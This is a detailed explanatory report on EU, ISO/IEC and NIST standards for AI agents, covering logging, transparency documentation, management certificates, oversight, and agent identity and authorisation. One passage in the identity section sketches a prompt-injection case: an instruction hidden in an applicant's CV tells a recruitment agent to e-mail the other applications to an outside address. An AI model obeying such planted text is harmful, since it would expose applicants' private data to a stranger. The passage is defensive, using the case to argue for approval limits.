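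Nannini and colleagues expect prEN 18229-1 to address the oversight problems of systems that carry out many steps alone. They base this on what Article 14 requires and say they are not describing the draft's wording. Their reasoning shows what a good standard should contain, but it is weak evidence that this one will. They do cite public statements in which CEN-CENELEC recognises that agents raise distinct compliance problems.

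Two related drafts show signs of attention to agents. According to Nannini and colleagues, the risk management draft requires providers to consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is in operation, and the cybersecurity draft explicitly identifies open-ended code execution as a risk, which is directly relevant to coding agents.

The Future Society, a policy organisation that Nannini and colleagues quote, was less hopeful and concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Outsiders can't properly check either view until they can read the final drafts.

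### Why ISO/IEC 42001 cannot replace EN 18286

Many companies already use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023 for managing AI within an organisation, but following it does not give them a presumption under Article 17. The Commission examined the standard and ruled it unsuitable because of "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system.

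In ISO's management standards, risk means the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Suppose an AI recruitment agent wrongly rejects a few qualified applicants each month, and none of them complains. The company may see little risk to its own objectives, but the applicants have suffered harm that the Act requires the provider to address.

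The purposes of the two systems differ in a similar way. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage AI responsibly in light of its own goals and circumstances. Article 17 requires a system that ensures compliance with the Act, and a provider can't give compliance less weight.

CEN and CENELEC have also been considering adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, and their enquiry ran until 12 February 2026. Adoption would add "EN" to the start of its name but would not create a presumption of conformity, because only citation under the AI Act does that. According to ETUC's newsletter, ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover all of the Act's quality management requirements, and EN 18286 should do so instead.

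A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can compare its existing procedures with EN 18286, keep those that serve both standards and add what is missing. But the certificate alone does not prove to a customer that an agent or its provider complies with the Act.

### Who writes the standards, and who can read them?

Whoever writes the logging standard will influence how much people can later find out about an agent's decisions. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying, argues that this work is too secretive. In July 2025 it complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission had not made CEN and CENELEC publish the interests that JTC 21's members represent, or the minutes of their meetings. It also complained that big technology companies prevail in the process, according to the Ombudsman's letter opening the inquiry.

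Corporate Europe Observatory relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and expected the Commission to monitor their development closely. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. The group concluded that the drafting process must be open too, with rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

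The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. It said that drafts and minutes have no legal effect before then, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations. It also said it did not hold a list of the experts' employers. JTC 21's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert.

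This answer is convincing about the legal status of drafts but less convincing about the influence of the experts who write them. By the time the Commission cites a standard, the experts have already decided what it should contain. The Commission can reject the standard but says it is not allowed to interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements. The choice of which tool calls an agent must log could easily count as technical, even though it affects whether a rejected applicant can learn what happened.

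The bodies' rules also make it hard to trace who argued for what. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission pointed to transparency as a principle in CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct. But under the same code, participants who use information from outside the official minutes may not reveal other participants' names or affiliations without their consent.

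In a reply that the Commission attached to its own, CEN and CENELEC confirmed that working documents should stay within the bodies involved, and noted that the public enquiry is open to all interested parties. They also said they had publicized the AI standards more than usual, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. The enquiry is an opportunity to correct a draft, but it comes late, and ETUC warns that some countries close their consultations before the general deadline.

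The two sides also disagree about the balance of interests. The Commission cites a 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. This does not fully answer the complaint, because an independent expert may be a consultant with corporate clients, and Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to name their clients. The survey results are also behind a personal login, so most people cannot check them.

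Groups outside the technology industry have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group on risk and quality management. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* credits it with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning. The EU helps fund such organisations, but the Commission accepts that the cost and length of the process still make it difficult to take part.

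The Commission rejected the proposal to apply its expert-group rules. Those rules ban conflicts of interest, which would exclude companies that provide AI systems, and JTC 21 needs those companies' expertise. This is a good reason not to copy the rules in full, but it does not explain why the names of participating companies could not be published.

The European Ombudsman pressed further for openness in an April 2026 letter, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure also extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting on what legal means the Commission had to require more transparency.

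In her decision of 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission, according to the case summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026). She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and added a series of suggestions. She made the request public two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026). The suggestions are not binding and give nobody a right to see JTC 21's minutes.

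Finished standards are easier to obtain. By the Commission's reasoning, EN 18286 became part of EU law when the Official Journal cited it in October 2026. A small company should therefore be able to request access to it from the Commission instead of buying a copy from a national standards body.

The general rules on European standards, set by a 2012 regulation, may also change. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a replacement, as Adach reported in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (OpenForum Europe, 2026). It would speed up standards development and give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the proposal, so it will probably come too late to affect most of the current draft AI standards.

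## What do the ISO/IEC standards require on transparency?

An agent builder can already use most of the relevant ISO/IEC standards, although following them gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act. Only some of them set requirements, which ISO and IEC mark with "shall". They use "should" for a recommendation and "can" for a possibility. Several of the standards share the main title *Information technology*, so people usually refer to them by number.

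| Standard | Subject | Requirements or guidance? | What an agent builder would do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 12792 | Information about AI systems | A classification, from which the builder chooses | Plan the agent's documentation |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Event logs | Requirements and recommendations | Decide which events to log, and justify the choice |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Managing AI within an organisation | Requirements, open to certification | Assign responsibility for documents, logs and incident messages |
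| ISO/IEC 42005 | Impact assessment | Guidance | Work out whom the agent may affect |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Human oversight | Guidance | Plan how people can intervene |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Vocabulary | Definitions | Use the same terms as suppliers and customers |

ISO sells the full texts. For 12792 and 24970, free previews contain the opening clauses and the headings of the rest.

### Describing an agent with ISO/IEC 12792

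ISO/IEC 12792 is a taxonomy, or organised list, of the information people may need about an AI system. ISO/IEC published it in November 2025 as *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems*, and CEN adopted it unchanged as a European standard.

Under this ISO/IEC standard, a system is transparent when appropriate information about it is available to its stakeholders. This involves much more than telling people that they are dealing with AI. The same agent may need several descriptions, because a customer needs to know whether it suits their work, while an auditor needs evidence that it meets particular requirements.

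The taxonomy has four levels. The context level covers a system's relationship with society, workers, consumers and the environment. The system level covers the whole product, including its purpose, limits and performance. Below these are the model level, which covers the models inside the product, and the dataset level, which is separate because several systems may use the same data.

The table applies some of these elements to the recruitment agent from the earlier example. The element names come from the standard, but the entries are invented.

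| Level | Element | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Labour practices | Recruiters use the ranking to choose whom to interview |
| System | Intended purposes | Ranking applicants for transport jobs |
| System | Functional limitations | Often fails to find foreign driving licences |
| System | Precluded uses | Rejecting applicants without a recruiter's approval |
| System | Logging and storing | Keeps tool calls, blocked actions and approvals for two years |
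| System | System decomposition | A language model, an e-mail tool, and another company's licence-checking agent |
| System | Human factors | Recruiters may approve long lists without reading them |
| Model | Dependence on other models | A smaller model extracts qualifications from CVs |
| Dataset | Data provenance | Past applications from three customers, used for testing |

The entry on foreign licences would help the logistics company most, because the company could then have an employee check applications from people with foreign licences.

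No heading in the standard specifically covers tools, permissions, autonomy or the person an agent acts for. A builder can still fit these in, for example by listing tools under "system decomposition" and default permissions under "configuration management". Another builder might put them elsewhere, which would make the two agents harder to compare. An agreed template for agents would solve this problem, and the standard's annex on transparency templates shows that ISO/IEC expects people to use templates.

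The taxonomy's treatment of components suits agents better, because one system's documentation can refer to all or part of another's. ISO/IEC gives the example of a company that builds a product on an open-source general-purpose model. The company describes its own product, refers to the existing description of the model's inner workings, and leaves out advice on uses that do not concern its product. The recruitment agent's builder could do the same with its language model and the licence-checking agent. But this works only if each supplier has written documentation, which is again uncertain for services that an agent discovers during a task.

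The standard also defines an "evolutive system" as one whose behaviour can change without explicit action by its developer. ISO/IEC's examples include systems with a storage component and systems that use feedback. An agent that remembers earlier tasks fits this description well. Its builder should explain what the agent remembers and how a user can delete those memories, because a test of the agent with an empty memory may not predict how it behaves after months of work.

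ISO/IEC 12792 does not require organisations to disclose every element. They can omit those that do not apply to a given system, or that would reveal proprietary code, breach a contract or harm someone's privacy. They can also weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each disclosure. This flexibility is sensible, since publishing an agent's exact security settings could help an attacker. But it also allows a company to organise its documents according to the standard while disclosing very little. A buyer who reads that an agent's documentation "follows ISO/IEC 12792" should therefore check which elements the company has filled in.

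### What an agent would log under ISO/IEC 24970

ISO/IEC 24970 sets requirements for recording what an AI system does. The most detailed public text is the draft that CEN and ISO circulated for a vote in November 2025, so the final wording may differ.

A log entry under this draft can have five parts: a time, a source, a type of event, the content and a level of severity. The recruitment agent's blocked web search could look like this:

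- **Time:** 09:02:40
- **Source:** recruitment agent, version 3.2, run 4471
- **Event:** blocked tool call
- **Content:** web search for applicant 91, no permission
- **Severity:** warning

The draft lets each system's builders decide which events to detect, which of those are relevant and which of the relevant ones to log, but they must consider risk when deciding. They must also explain and justify their criteria in the technical documentation, where applicable. For example, the recruitment agent's builder might log every report from the licence-checking agent but only a sample of successful file openings.

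Two builders could therefore both follow the standard yet keep very different logs. The written justification partly makes up for this, because it gives a customer or an auditor something specific to challenge. For example, if a builder has decided that blocked actions are irrelevant, a customer can ask why before buying the agent.

The draft's headings on what should trigger a log entry include software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, user requests and their outcomes, signs of bias, and human oversight. They do not mention tool calls or refused permissions. But the draft also lists communication between a system and its components and the use of external data as possible sources of log information, which would cover most tool calls.

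It also covers exchanges with other AI systems, such as one system handing a decision to another. The logging function must make it possible to trace connections between events where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant and technically feasible. For applicant 87, this would mean connecting the report of a missing licence to her fall from 12th to 171st place. Timestamps help with this, and the draft recommends a standard format for them and a way to determine the time zone. Without these, an investigator comparing the logs of two agents on servers in different countries might put the events in the wrong order.

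The general requirements do not oblige the two companies to use a shared reference number. The technical documentation must cover interfaces with other systems, where applicable, so it would be natural for the companies to agree on one there.

A log can also run out of space during a long task. The draft requires builders to document how the system handles such a failure, but its general requirements let them choose what the system does. An agent that keeps sending e-mails after its log has stopped leaves no record of them, so it would be safer to pause before consequential actions.

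Logging can slow a system down and add to its cost, as ISO/IEC acknowledges in the draft's introduction. Privacy is a particular concern for agents that use a browser, because their logs can include screenshots, and a screenshot of an inbox may show messages from people not involved in the task. The draft requires organisations to identify the privacy and security requirements that apply to their logs. It also describes de-identification, which means changing or removing data so that people cannot be identified from it.

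Even a careful builder will probably not choose the right events to log the first time. The draft's introduction says that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and that what is important may change as the system interacts with other AI systems. A builder should therefore review the choice after the first few months of use and again after adding a tool.

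**Status of the standard.** *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final draft stage by June 2026. Adam Leon Smith is a standards expert who co-wrote *AI Agents Under EU Law*. A final draft goes through a confirmation vote, in which at least 75% of the national bodies voting must approve it (ISO, 2026). A German catalogue entry for CEN's version already uses the number "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" but still labels the European text a final draft. Builders should treat the standard as a draft until ISO lists it as published.

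Smith also reported that prEN 18229-1, the European draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, had reached the enquiry stage. ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the general technical method, and the European standard is meant to connect that method to the AI Act. VDE, a German engineering association, says the European draft covers the events that deployers need to monitor and the contents of the instructions for use. The draft also separates changes inside the system, such as a drop in performance, from changes outside it, such as a new group of users. A builder who starts with ISO/IEC 24970 is therefore unlikely to waste the work, but will have to check it against the European text later.

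### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) sets requirements for how the organisation behind an agent manages its AI work. It applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI. It became a European standard after an enquiry that ended in February 2026, and Slovenia published its national edition that May.

An annex to the standard contains controls, which are measures that an organisation adopts to manage its AI risks. Four of them bear directly on transparency:

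- **Event logs.** The organisation decides at which stages of a system's life to keep logs, and must keep them at least while the system is in use.
- **Technical documentation.** It determines what users, partners and authorities need, and supplies it in a suitable form.
- **Information for users.** It works out what users need to know about the system and tells them.
- **Incident communication.** It has a documented plan for informing users about incidents.

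These controls ensure that somebody is responsible for the work, but let the organisation decide most of the content. For example, the control on logs does not specify whether the recruitment agent must record that a recruiter spent nine seconds approving 150 rejections. ISO/IEC 24970 would help the builder decide, and ISO/IEC 12792 would help with the documentation.

The incident plan concerns users, who in this example are the recruiters. Applicant 87 is not a user, so the plan does not have to include telling her that a faulty licence check affected her application. Another control requires a way for outsiders to report harm, but she can use it only if she suspects something went wrong.

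An organisation may leave out a control if it can justify doing so. It records its choices in a "statement of applicability", which is often more informative than the certificate. A buyer who sees only the certificate cannot tell whether the organisation has excluded the control on event logs, or why.

In the vocabulary of ISO/IEC 12792, an attestation is a statement that a particular product, system or organisation has been shown to meet specified requirements. Certification is an attestation by an independent third party, while a declaration is one that a company makes about itself. Each attestation has a scope, and a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 covers the organisation's management system, so it does not show that any one agent is accurate, safe or well documented.

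If the software company obtains its certificate in January and connects the recruitment agent to a new background-check service in June, the certificate can remain valid, because the auditor examined how the company manages changes, not this particular change. The company may have followed its procedure and still missed a fault in the new service. Conversely, a small company without a certificate may sell an agent with excellent instructions and complete logs.

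A certificate is still useful to a buyer, because a company with a working management system is more likely to keep its documents up to date and to have someone available when an agent goes wrong. But the buyer should first check that the certificate covers the part of the company that makes the agent. The buyer should then ask for the agent's own documentation and a sample log, since these describe the product it would use.

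### Impact assessment, human oversight and sub-agents

ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system and its foreseeable uses may affect individuals and society, including when to carry out an assessment and how to document it. The recruitment agent's builder would identify the people involved, such as applicants and recruiters, consider how the agent could benefit or harm them, and record the steps taken to address the harms. The ISO/IEC JTC 1 page for SC 42 lists ISO/IEC 42105 as a project titled "Guidance for human oversight of AI systems", so it too offers advice and does not set requirements.

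Both documents apply to an AI system, an approach that works best when the builder can say in advance where the system ends, which is harder with agents. Suppose the recruitment agent hands reference checks to a sub-agent that it finds during the task, and the sub-agent phones applicants' former managers. The builder's assessment may cover applicants and recruiters but not those managers, because nobody had planned the calls. The sub-agent's provider may have assessed phone calls in general without considering recruitment. Both assessments could then miss a manager who reveals a former employee's illness during a call.

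Nannini and colleagues summarise a similar criticism of the AI Act. The Act assumes separate technical products, stable risks and fixed roles, and legal scholars have found that these assumptions hold less well when systems adapt and delegate work. An assessment of one system at one time relies on much the same assumptions.

The ISO/IEC texts partly answer this. Their definition of a stakeholder includes anyone a decision or activity can affect, so the former managers qualify even though they have no contract with anyone in the chain. Under the draft of ISO/IEC 24970, logs can also include information from other AI systems and from observers outside the system's boundary. The vocabulary and logging method can therefore cover sub-agents, but a builder can't assess the effects without first knowing that a sub-agent may become involved.

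A practical solution is to assess what the agent is permitted to do. If it may delegate tasks, the assessment should cover the kinds of people a sub-agent could contact and set limits on that contact. For instance, the builder could let sub-agents search public registers but require a recruiter's approval before they phone anyone. The log would then record when an agent reached a limit, and the builder could update the assessment if this happened often.

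The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 defines a "controller" as an authorised human or another external agent that exercises control over a system. A log entry such as "controller approved the rejections" would therefore not prove that a person had approved them. If an organisation uses one AI agent to supervise another, its logs should show which approvals came from people and when control passed from one controller to another, which the draft calls "transfer of control".

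### Has ISO/IEC defined "AI agent"?

ISO/IEC 22989 has included a definition of "AI agent" since 2022, but it is much broader than the current use of the term. The *Glossary* of Eclipse Tractus-X, an open-source project, quotes the standard as defining an AI agent as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals, a description that fits a robot vacuum cleaner. The definition does not mention planning several steps, using software tools or acting on someone's behalf. The glossary takes its definition of "agentic system" from a different source, which includes limited supervision in the meaning.

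A draft amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 on generative AI would leave this definition unchanged. National bodies voted on the draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), between August and November 2025. It adds definitions of terms such as "large language model", "foundation model", "prompt" and "token", but none of an AI agent. The closest is for systems that retrieve existing data to help them generate new content. An agent may do this, but so may a chatbot that can't act outside the conversation.

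The new terms would still help a builder describe an agent's parts consistently. For example, "foundation model" means a model that people can use for a wide range of tasks or easily adapt to them, which is close to the Act's "general-purpose AI model". ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) had aimed to publish the amendment on 26 October 2026, while the catalogue entry for the European version gives a date in March 2027. In October 2025, SC 42 registered a project for a second amendment, but the public entry for ISO/IEC's *Amendment 2* (2025) does not give its subject, so there is no reason yet to expect it to include a new definition of agents.

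ISO/IEC 22989 also has a scale for levels of automation, which may be more useful to a builder than its definition of an agent. Nannini and colleagues equate a fully autonomous agent with the fifth level. They distinguish it from a system that could change its own goals or intended domain of use without outside control, which they regard as science fiction. "Autonomous" in a sales brochure could suggest either. A builder can avoid the confusion by stating the level and listing which actions the agent takes without approval.

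## What does NIST ask for, and what is it adding for agents?

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of 2023 covers all kinds of AI systems and has no separate part on agents. NIST started a programme on agents in 2026, but most of what it had published by December was drafts, outlines and blog posts. The programme is mainly about security, such as how a company's computers can recognise an agent and limit what it does. It deals much less with whether a person knows that an AI is calling.

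### The four functions of the AI RMF

The framework divides the work into four functions. The company that builds the recruitment agent from the earlier example might use them like this:

- **Govern:** it decides who is responsible for the agent's risks and which rules its staff must follow.
- **Map:** it describes what the agent is for, where customers will use it and whom it may affect.
- **Measure:** it tests the agent and assesses the risks it has mapped.
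- **Manage:** it deals with the most serious risks first and watches the agent after release.

These functions contain 72 subcategories, each describing a result in a sentence or two. NIST lets each organisation decide how to achieve those results and how much risk to accept. NIST describes the framework as intended for voluntary use and does not certify anyone against it.

"Accountable and transparent" is one of the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it, whether or not they know it. Accountability requires transparency, since people can hardly challenge a decision they cannot find out about. NIST adds that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair.

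This definition allows for someone who talks to an AI without realising it, which is the situation that Article 50(1) of the AI Act is meant to prevent. But none of the 72 subcategories expressly calls for telling that person. The ones that matter most for transparency are about knowing the system, documenting it and watching it:

| Subcategory | What the organisation does | Example for the recruitment agent |
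|---|---|---|
| Govern 6.1 | Sets policies for risks from third parties | Decides which outside agents it may consult |
| Map 2.2 | Documents the system's knowledge limits and how people will oversee its output | Notes that it often fails to find foreign driving licences |
| Measure 2.4 | Monitors the system's behaviour in use | Counts blocked tool calls each week |
| Measure 2.8 | Examines and documents transparency and accountability risks | See the next example |
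| Measure 2.9 | Explains, validates and documents the model, and interprets its output in context | Explains what a high rank does and does not mean |
| Manage 3.2 | Monitors pre-trained models | Repeats its tests when the language model changes |
| Manage 4.1 | Carries out a monitoring plan after release, with ways to appeal and override | Gives rejected applicants a route to a human recruiter |
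| Manage 4.3 | Communicates incidents and errors to those concerned, including affected communities | Tells applicants about a faulty licence check |

Manage 4.3 goes further than the incident plan in ISO/IEC 42001 and includes the people affected. This would help applicant 87, whom the agent moved down the list because of a mistaken licence check.

### What a builder would produce for Measure 2.8

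Under Measure 2.8, the organisation examines and documents the risks "associated with transparency and accountability" that it has already mapped. A builder could meet this with a short record for each release. The findings below are invented.

| Risk | Check | Finding | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters cannot tell why an applicant moved down the list | Ten recruiters try to explain five rankings | Only three succeed | Show the reason for every large move |
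| Nobody answers for a wrong licence report | Read the contract with the licence-checking company | It has no clause on errors | Negotiate one, and name an employee to handle complaints |
| Applicants do not know that an agent ranked them | Read four customers' application forms | Two do not mention it | Supply a standard notice |

Such a record is more useful than a general statement that the company values transparency, because a customer can ask to see the test and check whether the builder made the change. It also helps with the Act's paperwork, since the first finding could go into the instructions for use and the second could lead to the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires.

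But the builder could also examine the third risk, document it and decide to do nothing about it. That would arguably still satisfy Measure 2.8, because NIST lets organisations set their own risk tolerance. By contrast, Article 26(11) will require the logistics company to inform its applicants once the high-risk rules apply.

### The 2024 profile and the 2026 revision

NIST adapts the framework to particular technologies through documents called profiles. The Generative AI Profile, finished in July 2024, lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse and suggests more than 200 actions to address them. The risks include false statements that a model presents confidently, people relying too much on a system, and hidden problems in components from other suppliers.

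For Measure 2.8, the profile suggests, among other things, testing the instructions for use on actual users and keeping a tamper-proof history of generated content. Testing the instructions works as well for an agent as for a chatbot, but the history needs adapting, because a record of every text the recruitment agent wrote would leave out the applications it opened and the searches it tried to make. The profile is mostly about content, so a builder has to extend it to cover an agent's actions.

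In July 2025, the US government told NIST in its AI Action Plan to revise the AI RMF and remove its references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 for public comment on 9 December 2026. The 2023 framework remains the current version until NIST finishes the new one. The draft keeps the same four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, so companies that have organised their records under them will probably be able to keep that structure.

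The draft is called the "SI Risk Management Framework". SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". Despite the name, the framework is not limited to exceptionally powerful systems. Older NIST documents keep their titles, so both "AI agent" and "SI agent" appear in NIST's work.

### What has come of the agent programme?

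NIST launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), since renamed CAISSI. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* gives two reasons for it: agents can now work alone for hours, and companies may hold back from using agents they cannot trust or connect to other systems. The announcement also mentions "cementing U.S. dominance" in the technology, so the initiative is industrial policy as well as safety work.

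It has three strands, which NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes in more detail:

- **Standards led by industry.** NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines. It also works to keep the United States in a leading position in international standards bodies.
- **Open protocols.** NIST looks for obstacles that prevent agents from working together, while the National Science Foundation funds the development and security of open-source projects.
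- **Research.** NIST studies how agents can prove their identity, and develops security tests whose results could help buyers compare products.

None of the three strands is about notices to the public. The results so far are uneven:

| Subject | What NIST has published | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity and authorisation | Concept paper, summary of comments, blog posts | Early |
| Security controls for single-agent and multi-agent systems | Concept paper that proposes both | No draft listed in October 2026 |
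| Attacks on agents | Classification of attacks and defences | Public draft |
| Incidents during training and testing | Ten voluntary practices, with two other agencies | Version 1.0 |
| Documentation of models and datasets | Outline, in 2025 | Proposal for standards bodies |

**Agent security.** In January 2026, CAISI issued a request for information on securing agents, which collects evidence but sets no rules. Responses were due by 9 March. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the topics included human supervision, secure development, the logging of an agent's actions, and how tools expose an agent to attack.

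On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on machine learning, with a focus on agents and how to protect them. It includes an index of attacks and is open for comment until 18 December. A shared vocabulary should make suppliers' test reports easier to compare. When two companies report testing for "prompt injection" (hiding instructions in material that the agent reads), a buyer needs to know that they mean the same thing.

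In May, NIST also held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection and clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as areas for further work. Applicant 87's case shows why both are needed, since three companies each held part of the explanation.

The most finished text is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with two US security agencies, NSA and CISA. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks, rather than ordinary businesses that buy a booking agent. Its definition of agents is more widely useful. It defines them as systems that interact with an environment, receive information and act on their own towards a specified goal. They typically combine a generative model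 with software that gives it tools, and they may contain several sub-agents. This definition fits the agents on sale today much better than the one in ISO/IEC 22989.

**Control overlays.** NIST's catalogue SP 800-53 lists security and privacy controls for computer systems, such as limits on who may open a file. An overlay adapts these controls to a particular kind of system by selecting some, changing others and adding guidance. In August 2025, NIST proposed five overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for several agents working together.

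As of 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* listed no draft of either agent overlay. The only overlay with an outline, dated January 2026, was for predictive AI, which estimates future results from past data. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* gives résumé review as an example of predictive AI, so the recruitment agent's builder could find the outline relevant to ranking applicants. The builder would still have to choose its own controls for the parts that make the product an agent, which are its e-mails and its exchanges with the licence-checking agent.

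**Documenting models and datasets.** NIST has also tried to speed up formal standards through "zero drafts". It writes an early text with public input and offers it to a standards body, which can change or reject it. One of the first subjects was the documentation of AI models and datasets, and NIST published an outline for it in 2025. A common format would help an agent's builder compare language models before choosing one. It would give customers only part of what they need to know about the finished agent, because documentation of a model and its training data doesn't cover the agent's tools and permissions.

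### How an agent could prove who it is and what it may do

NIST's work on agent identity has gone furthest in public discussion. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds practical demonstrations with commercially available products. The project would apply to AI agents the identity standards that companies already use. *Shaping the future of AI security*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists several standards that the paper considers, including OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE.

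The steps below show how these three could work together when a recruiter, R. Vogel, asks the recruitment agent to rank applicants. They broadly follow the sequence in *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture*, by the IT consultancy Infosys.

1. The logistics company gives the agent an account of its own and makes an employee responsible for it. The agent does not borrow Vogel's password.
2. When the agent starts, a trusted service checks which program is running and on which machine. If both are as expected, the service issues a digital certificate that names the agent and expires within, say, an hour. SPIFFE is a standard for such credentials.
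3. The agent contacts the database of applications and presents the certificate. It also uses a secret key to answer a fresh challenge from the database. Someone who had merely copied the certificate could not do this.
4. Vogel signs in through OpenID Connect and approves the task. An authorisation server then issues a token, which is a signed digital permission. It names Vogel as the person the agent acts for, and lets the agent read applications for this one job for the next 15 minutes. OAuth is the standard for issuing such permissions.
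5. The database checks the token's signature, expiry time and limits at each request. It lets the agent read application 87 and refuses to let the agent delete it.
6. The log records both names, so an investigator can later tell what the agent did for Vogel from what she did herself.

The second and third steps establish who the agent is, and the fourth and fifth establish what it may do. A company needs both, because an agent with a genuine identity may still try something that nobody has authorised. If the agent used Vogel's password, the database could not tell them apart, and the agent could do everything she can, including deleting applications.

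The short expiry times limit the damage from theft. A stolen token that lasts 15 minutes soon becomes useless, whereas a stolen password may work for months. But an agent on a long task must keep renewing its permission, and the company has to decide when a renewal needs Vogel's approval again. Vogel will probably start approving renewals without reading them if every one needs approval, but if none do, a short permission may in practice last all week.

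Chains of agents are harder to handle. When the recruitment agent consults the licence-checking agent, it should pass on only the right to check one licence, and the other company should be able to verify that this right originally came from Vogel. WorkOS, which sells identity software, notes that NIST treats such chains as an open question. The concept paper also concentrates on agents inside an organisation. According to Hogan Lovells, it does not cover outside agents from untrusted sources. That would exclude a stranger's agent that writes to a removal company, even though this is the kind of agent whose identity the recipient has most reason to doubt.

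A valid credential does not show that the agent is behaving well, either. Suppose an applicant hides an instruction in a CV for the agent to e-mail all the other applications to an outside address. The agent is genuine and allowed to read those applications, so it can retrieve them from the database. Only a separate limit, such as a rule that a person must approve every e-mail, would stop the agent from sending them.

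Galluzzo (2026), in the November conference talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, said the concept paper had drawn more than 600 formal responses. In a blog post that August, NIST used the comments to describe weak practices in companies adopting agents, and observed that many of these problems have troubled identity management for decades. This is fairly encouraging, because companies can correct old mistakes with existing methods without waiting for a new standard. The OpenID Foundation (2026) was more cautious in its response to the request on agent security, warning of a mismatch between the detailed control that people expect over agents and what organisations have put in place.

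The project has not yet produced its intended practical guide. The centre has released a summary of the comments and opened a website for further material. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* says the centre will publish resources and take feedback as it goes, instead of setting one deadline. Industry groups have moved faster. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) appeared on 20 March, before NIST had finished collecting comments.

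### Trusting an agent and knowing that it is one

NIST's agent work aims to let an organisation trust an agent with its data and systems, while Article 50(1) is meant to ensure that a person knows they are dealing with AI. An agent can meet either aim without meeting the other.

An agent could satisfy every step above and still break Article 50(1). Suppose a sales agent has a valid certificate, narrow permissions and a complete log, but introduces itself to customers on the telephone as "Thomas" without saying it is an AI system. The customers never see the certificate, so it doesn't tell them what they are talking to. Conversely, a security officer should switch off an agent that uses an employee's password to read files it does not need, even if it meets Article 50(1) by clearly announcing that it is an AI system.

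The two kinds of work can still support each other. The Guidelines call for an agent to disclose on whose behalf it acts, and the token in the fourth step already contains this information in a form software can check. A builder could have the agent's spoken or written notice take the name from the token, so that a confused or manipulated agent could not simply make up a principal. The builder would have to choose the right name, since a customer needs to hear the company's name, not the name of the employee who started the task. The identity wallets that the Guidelines suggest could carry similar information between organisations.

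This would help only with the second half of the notice. NIST's identity project offers no test of whether the agent has recognised that a human is on the line, or whether that human has understood the words.

### What weight do NIST documents carry in the United States?

NIST is not a regulator, and a private company does not break the law just by ignoring the AI RMF. NIST's documents gain force when others rely on them. For example, a customer can write the framework into a contract and sue if the supplier does not follow it. Many of the framework's subcategories are broad, so a promise to "align with NIST" gives the customer little to enforce. The contract should name the documents the customer expects, such as a monitoring plan under Manage 4.1.

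Following NIST's guidance can also have legal consequences under state law. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025 offers a defence to a company that discovers its own violation, for example through an internal review, and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. This defence is weaker than the EU's presumption of conformity because it helps a company answer an accusation but does not establish in advance that its product meets the law's requirements.

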